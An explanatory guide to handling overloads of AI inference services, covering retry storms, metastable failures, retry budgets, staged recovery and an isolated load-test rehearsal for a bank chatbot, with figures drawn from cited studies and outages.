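Some common measurements don't show an overload. During the Fill and Squeeze attack, Wang and colleagues saw the number of waiting requests climb while the number of running requests did not, so an operator who tracked only running requests would probably have missed the overload.

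vLLM's count of processed prompt tokens has a similar gap. It adds a prompt only when the first token of the reply appears, so it leaves out prompts whose senders gave up before then. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, found that it missed between a third and a half of the prompt work on an overloaded server. A second vLLM counter records each prompt when the server admits it, so a widening gap between the two is a useful warning.

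Alarms also need enough traffic to detect a problem. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the 156 serious incidents in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, and the study lists low traffic among the reasons for late detection. An operator can send a harmless test request to every low-traffic endpoint once a minute.

### Attack, popular launch or fault?

Even specialists can mistake an internal fault for an attack. In November 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare grew past a size limit and crashed the machines that route its customers' traffic. According to Computer Weekly, Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a huge DDoS attack, because the service briefly recovered several times and the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail too.

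All three causes can also occur within hours of each other. On the morning of 8 November 2023, OpenAI had a 94-minute outage that it traced to a memory fault and far more requests than on any earlier day. Less than five hours after that outage ended, more outages began, which OpenAI later linked to a DDoS-like traffic pattern.

| Clue | Popular launch | Attack | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
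| Start | After an announcement or news report | Often no obvious event | Soon after a release, new setting or maintenance |
| Traffic | Many new users with varied requests | More requests, or the same number with more tokens each | Normal until retries begin |
| Behaviour | People read replies and ask follow-up questions | Similar requests continue whatever the reply | Regular customers repeat failed requests |

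None of these clues is conclusive. An attacker can time an attack to coincide with a launch, and the November 2023 attacks began as OpenAI was unveiling new products, according to The Stack. If the old version is still available, rolling back a recent release is a quick way to test whether a fault in it is causing the problem.

The first containment steps should therefore work whatever the cause. A cap on total work in progress, a limit for each customer and a shorter maximum reply all reduce the load from an attack, a launch or a faulty program, and the operator can undo them within minutes. Blocking a country or a network should wait for evidence, because a block based on a wrong diagnosis shuts out customers without fixing anything.

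### Why an overload can outlast its cause

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 900. Each customer's software, the client, gives up on a request after 30 seconds and retries up to three times. A fault then halves the service's capacity for two minutes. Even without retries, the queue grows by 400 requests a second and reaches 48,000.

When full capacity returns, each new request has at least 48 seconds of work ahead of it. Its sender gives up and resends it before the server reaches it, so the server works through requests that nobody is waiting for. Senders eventually try each request four times, which raises the load to as many as 3,600 attempts a second. The machines run at full speed, but hardly anyone gets an answer. Without retries, the spare capacity of 100 requests a second would have cleared the backlog in eight minutes.

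Engineers call this a retry storm. It is one kind of metastable failure, in which feedback keeps a system overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by engineers at a large cloud company, describes such failures as rare, but they can be severe. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 of them at 11 organisations and attributed at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in a decade to this pattern. Retries sustained more than half of the failures it found in public reports. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and engineers usually had to cut the load to end them.

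Huang and colleagues also prove that a system can't get stuck in this way if its normal load is below:

normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest reduction in capacity)

The number of requests a service can safely handle depends on both the number of attempts per request and any loss of capacity. With four attempts per request and no loss of capacity, a service that can process 1,000 attempts a second can safely handle only 250 requests a second. To handle its normal 900 requests a second safely, it would need capacity for more than 3,600 attempts a second. Few operators would pay for that, so they need to reduce the number of retries instead.

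Zhang and Wang produced a retry storm on a vLLM server with one Nvidia H100 chip. Calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times. With retries off, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. With retries on, the server completed work at 95% to 98% of capacity, but none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge ever got an answer.

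Stopping work on abandoned requests never restored service on its own in these tests. The typical retry reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its deadline, so the server began processing the prompt just as the client gave up again. After a smaller surge, which left a backlog of about 54 seconds, the server recovered despite the retries. A backlog approaching the clients' timeout is therefore a good trigger for an urgent alarm. The tests used artificial prompts and a single retry policy, and if clients waited longer, it would take a larger backlog to start the same cycle.

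AI agents can cause a metastable failure without any retries. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed recorded coding sessions on a server that normally reused 95% of each prompt from its cache. They doubled the number of new sessions for ten minutes. The extra sessions pushed one another's text out of the cache, so the server had to process it again. This slowed every session, so more of them stayed open and competed for the cache.

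In the hour after the surge, goodput was 17 sessions instead of 138, and the median time to first token reached about a minute. Before the surge, the server used a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and neither queue length nor KV cache use gave much warning. The number of open sessions and the share of prompt text reused from the cache are better warning signs for agent workloads.

In another test, Lu and colleagues ended all the sessions that a surge had added, and service recovered within two minutes. When they let those sessions finish normally, the server was still overloaded more than an hour later.

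### Limiting retries

Retries at a fixed interval arrive in waves. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that uses several AI providers, simulates 100 agents that all switch to a provider with a limit of 15 requests a minute. Serving them all would take almost seven minutes, so retrying every second makes the overload worse.

Random delays spread out the waves of retries, and backoff also makes the delays longer. A client might wait a random time of up to one second before its first retry, up to two before the second and up to four before the third. But the total number of attempts stays the same if every request still leads to four.

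A retry budget reduces the total number of requests. In Google's *Handling Overload*, a client makes at most three attempts per request, and retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In the worst case, this limits load to about 1.1 times its normal level instead of three times. In the example, 900 requests become at most about 990, just within the capacity of 1,000, and the safe limit rises from 250 to 909. But if evictions also cut capacity to 600, the safe limit falls to 545.

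Only one layer of software should retry a failed request. If an app, a gateway and a program behind it each make four attempts, one question can turn into 64 requests. Google prevents this with an error message that means "overloaded; don't retry", which each layer passes back to the one above.

Google's clients also hold back some requests without sending them. Each client counts the requests its application attempted in the last two minutes and the number the server accepted. It then rejects a new request with probability:

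max(0, (requests − K × accepts)/(requests + 1))

With 3,600 requests, 1,000 accepts and K = 2, the probability is 1,600/3,601, or about 44%. Roughly 2,000 requests still reach the server, which refuses half of them. Setting K to 1.1 raises the probability to 69% and lets about 1,100 through. Google generally prefers 2 because clients then find out sooner that the server has recovered.

The rule fails if the server accepts every request and lets requests time out in the queue, because accepts then equal requests and the formula gives zero. Attackers won't run the rule on their own machines, so the gateway still has to enforce limits.

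Zhang and Wang compared a retry budget with coalescing, in which a retry joins the work already in progress on the same request. The table combines two sets of runs. "Later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge.

| Control | Surge calls answered | Later calls answered within two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Coalescing | 100%, nearly half of them late | 83–90% |
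| Retry budget, with abandoned work stopped at once | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing, with abandoned work stopped after ten seconds | 100%, some late | 89% |

Coalescing suits an agent that can't finish its task without an answer, while a budget that also stops abandoned work suits a chatbot whose users have moved on. The two conflict if the server stops abandoned work immediately, because a retry then has no running request to join. Service didn't recover in the test of that combination. Coalescing also needs an identifier that stays the same across retries, which some standard client software doesn't send.

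### The response in order

OpenAI's outage of 20 April 2026 illustrates why the order of response matters. A brief fault overloaded the system that authorises ChatGPT requests, and retries, caching and routing made the overload worse. Some users had to log in again, which put more load on the login systems. OpenAI reversed changes that had increased traffic, moved users gradually to healthy machines and cached authorisation results for longer. Authorisation recovered after about an hour, but ChatGPT took another 40 minutes to recover fully.

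The operator first **contains the overload** by applying the general caps, cutting retries and stopping all new releases. If agent sessions from a surge are still filling the cache, ending them may be the fastest remedy. Some will belong to honest customers, so the host should save each session's progress before ending it.

The operator then **protects essential uses** by moving them to their reserved capacity or fallback. At Google, a request passes its priority on to any further requests it triggers, so a critical request doesn't fail because a minor component gave part of it low priority.

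**Preserving evidence** has to start before the service recovers, because restarting a machine erases its memory. Before a mass restart, engineers can take one affected machine out of service and save its logs, settings and queue contents. They should also record which accounts sent the most work and when the team first learned of the incident, since legal reporting deadlines may depend on that time. Saved prompts can contain personal data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

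The operator should **tell customers** what has failed, what still works and when to expect the next update. During the November 2023 attack, OpenAI posted nothing in its incident log between 12:56 and 17:23, although the outages continued. Early notices should describe symptoms and leave out the cause until there is evidence for it. The service should also send messages that customers' software can act on, such as an error that gives the number of seconds to wait before retrying.

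The next step is to deal with **the backlog**. A chatbot question that is half an hour old is probably worthless and can be dropped, while a request for an overnight report should stay in the queue. If every request matters equally, serving the newest first can help, because the senders of the oldest may have given up. In one of Zhang and Wang's tests, a system that limited outstanding requests and served the newest first answered 93% to 94% of the surge calls, compared with about 52% without controls.

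Stored jobs should restart a few at a time. OpenAI reported that on 4 March 2026, one of its scheduling systems ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which reduced model capacity and disrupted the API for about 30 minutes.

Traffic should also **return in stages**. In the retry-storm example, the first stage could be 225 requests a second, a quarter of normal demand and below the safe limit of 250. The operator would wait for the queue to empty before moving to 450, 675 and finally 900. OpenAI ended its outage on the morning of 8 November 2023 by limiting traffic, restarting the service and slowly letting users back.

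Some systems need a larger cut in traffic to recover. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, a server with a small cache recovered from a fourfold surge only when new sessions fell to a fifth of their normal rate. The operator should also warn its DDoS protection provider before traffic returns. During its July 2026 outage, OpenAI had to ask its supplier to lift the automatic DDoS protection.

The last step is to **check data received during the attack**. If the bank used fixed rules for three hours at peak times, up to 108,000 payments went through without being checked by the fraud model. With spare capacity equal to 20% of peak traffic, the model could check them in 15 hours. Some of the stolen money will be gone by then, but the bank can still block the stolen cards. Staff should also review alerts that they closed in bulk, replies that skipped a safety filter and agent tasks that stopped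 halfway.

### Rehearsing on an isolated copy

A test on a live service can cause a real outage. Huang and colleagues describe a peak-load test that set off a metastable failure at Twitter on a busy day. Engineers cut the load three times, but the success rate stayed below target until they restarted the service.

The bank should therefore rehearse on an isolated copy of its chatbot, gateway and call-centre queue. An open-weight model can stand in for each provider's model, so no test traffic reaches the providers. Managers and any company whose machines the copy uses need to authorise the test in writing. The copy should use invented customer data, have no connection to real payments and have its own spending limit. One person must have the authority to stop the test at any time.

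The testers don't need attack prompts. Serving software such as vLLM can ignore the marker that ends a reply and keep generating up to a chosen length, as Zhang and Wang did. For one hour, the bank could send this mixture:

- 500 ordinary conversations, including 50 reports of lost cards
- 100 costly conversations with replies of the maximum length
- 200 junk reports of lost cards

Halfway through the hour, the testers disconnect the main model, then reconnect it when the hour ends. Ordinary traffic continues until the service recovers or two hours have passed since the disconnection.

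The testers should time the switch to the second model separately from the recovery. When an OpenAI service lost capacity in one region on 19 July 2026, engineers took 38 minutes to begin redirecting traffic, and service returned 19 minutes after that.

The testers also need to define recovery. Zhang and Wang required at least 98% of calls to get an answer on time in two consecutive one-minute windows, with almost nothing left in the queue. At 500 conversations an hour, the bank would have only about eight a minute, so it could use two 12-minute windows of about 100 each. The table gives possible criteria and an illustrative result.

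| Measure | Pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput during the attack | At least 450 of 500 ordinary conversations get a useful answer in time | 459, pass |
| Real lost-card reports | At least 48 of 50 reach a person within five minutes | 38, fail |
| Legitimate refusals | At most 15 of 500 | 12, pass |
| Cost during the attack | At most $125 | $60, pass |
| Switching time | At most 5 minutes | 2 minutes, pass |
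| Recovery time | At most 2 hours | 78 minutes, pass |

The bank passes five of the six tests but fails this rehearsal because junk reports kept 12 real customers waiting too long for help with lost cards. That help is part of the chatbot's minimum acceptable service. The bank could put reports from logged-in customers first and automatically block their cards while they wait, then run the test again.

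The bank should run the test at least three times, with the traffic in a different order each time, because chance can decide whether a borderline case passes. With one of the queue limits that Zhang and Wang tried, the server recovered in only one of two runs. The bank should also replace the hostile traffic with 300 extra ordinary conversations in one run, to see whether its controls would turn customers away during a popular launch.

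An hour-long test can't show whether the call centre could cope with a 25-hour attack. To check that, managers can phone the staff on each shift of the rota to find out how many could come in.
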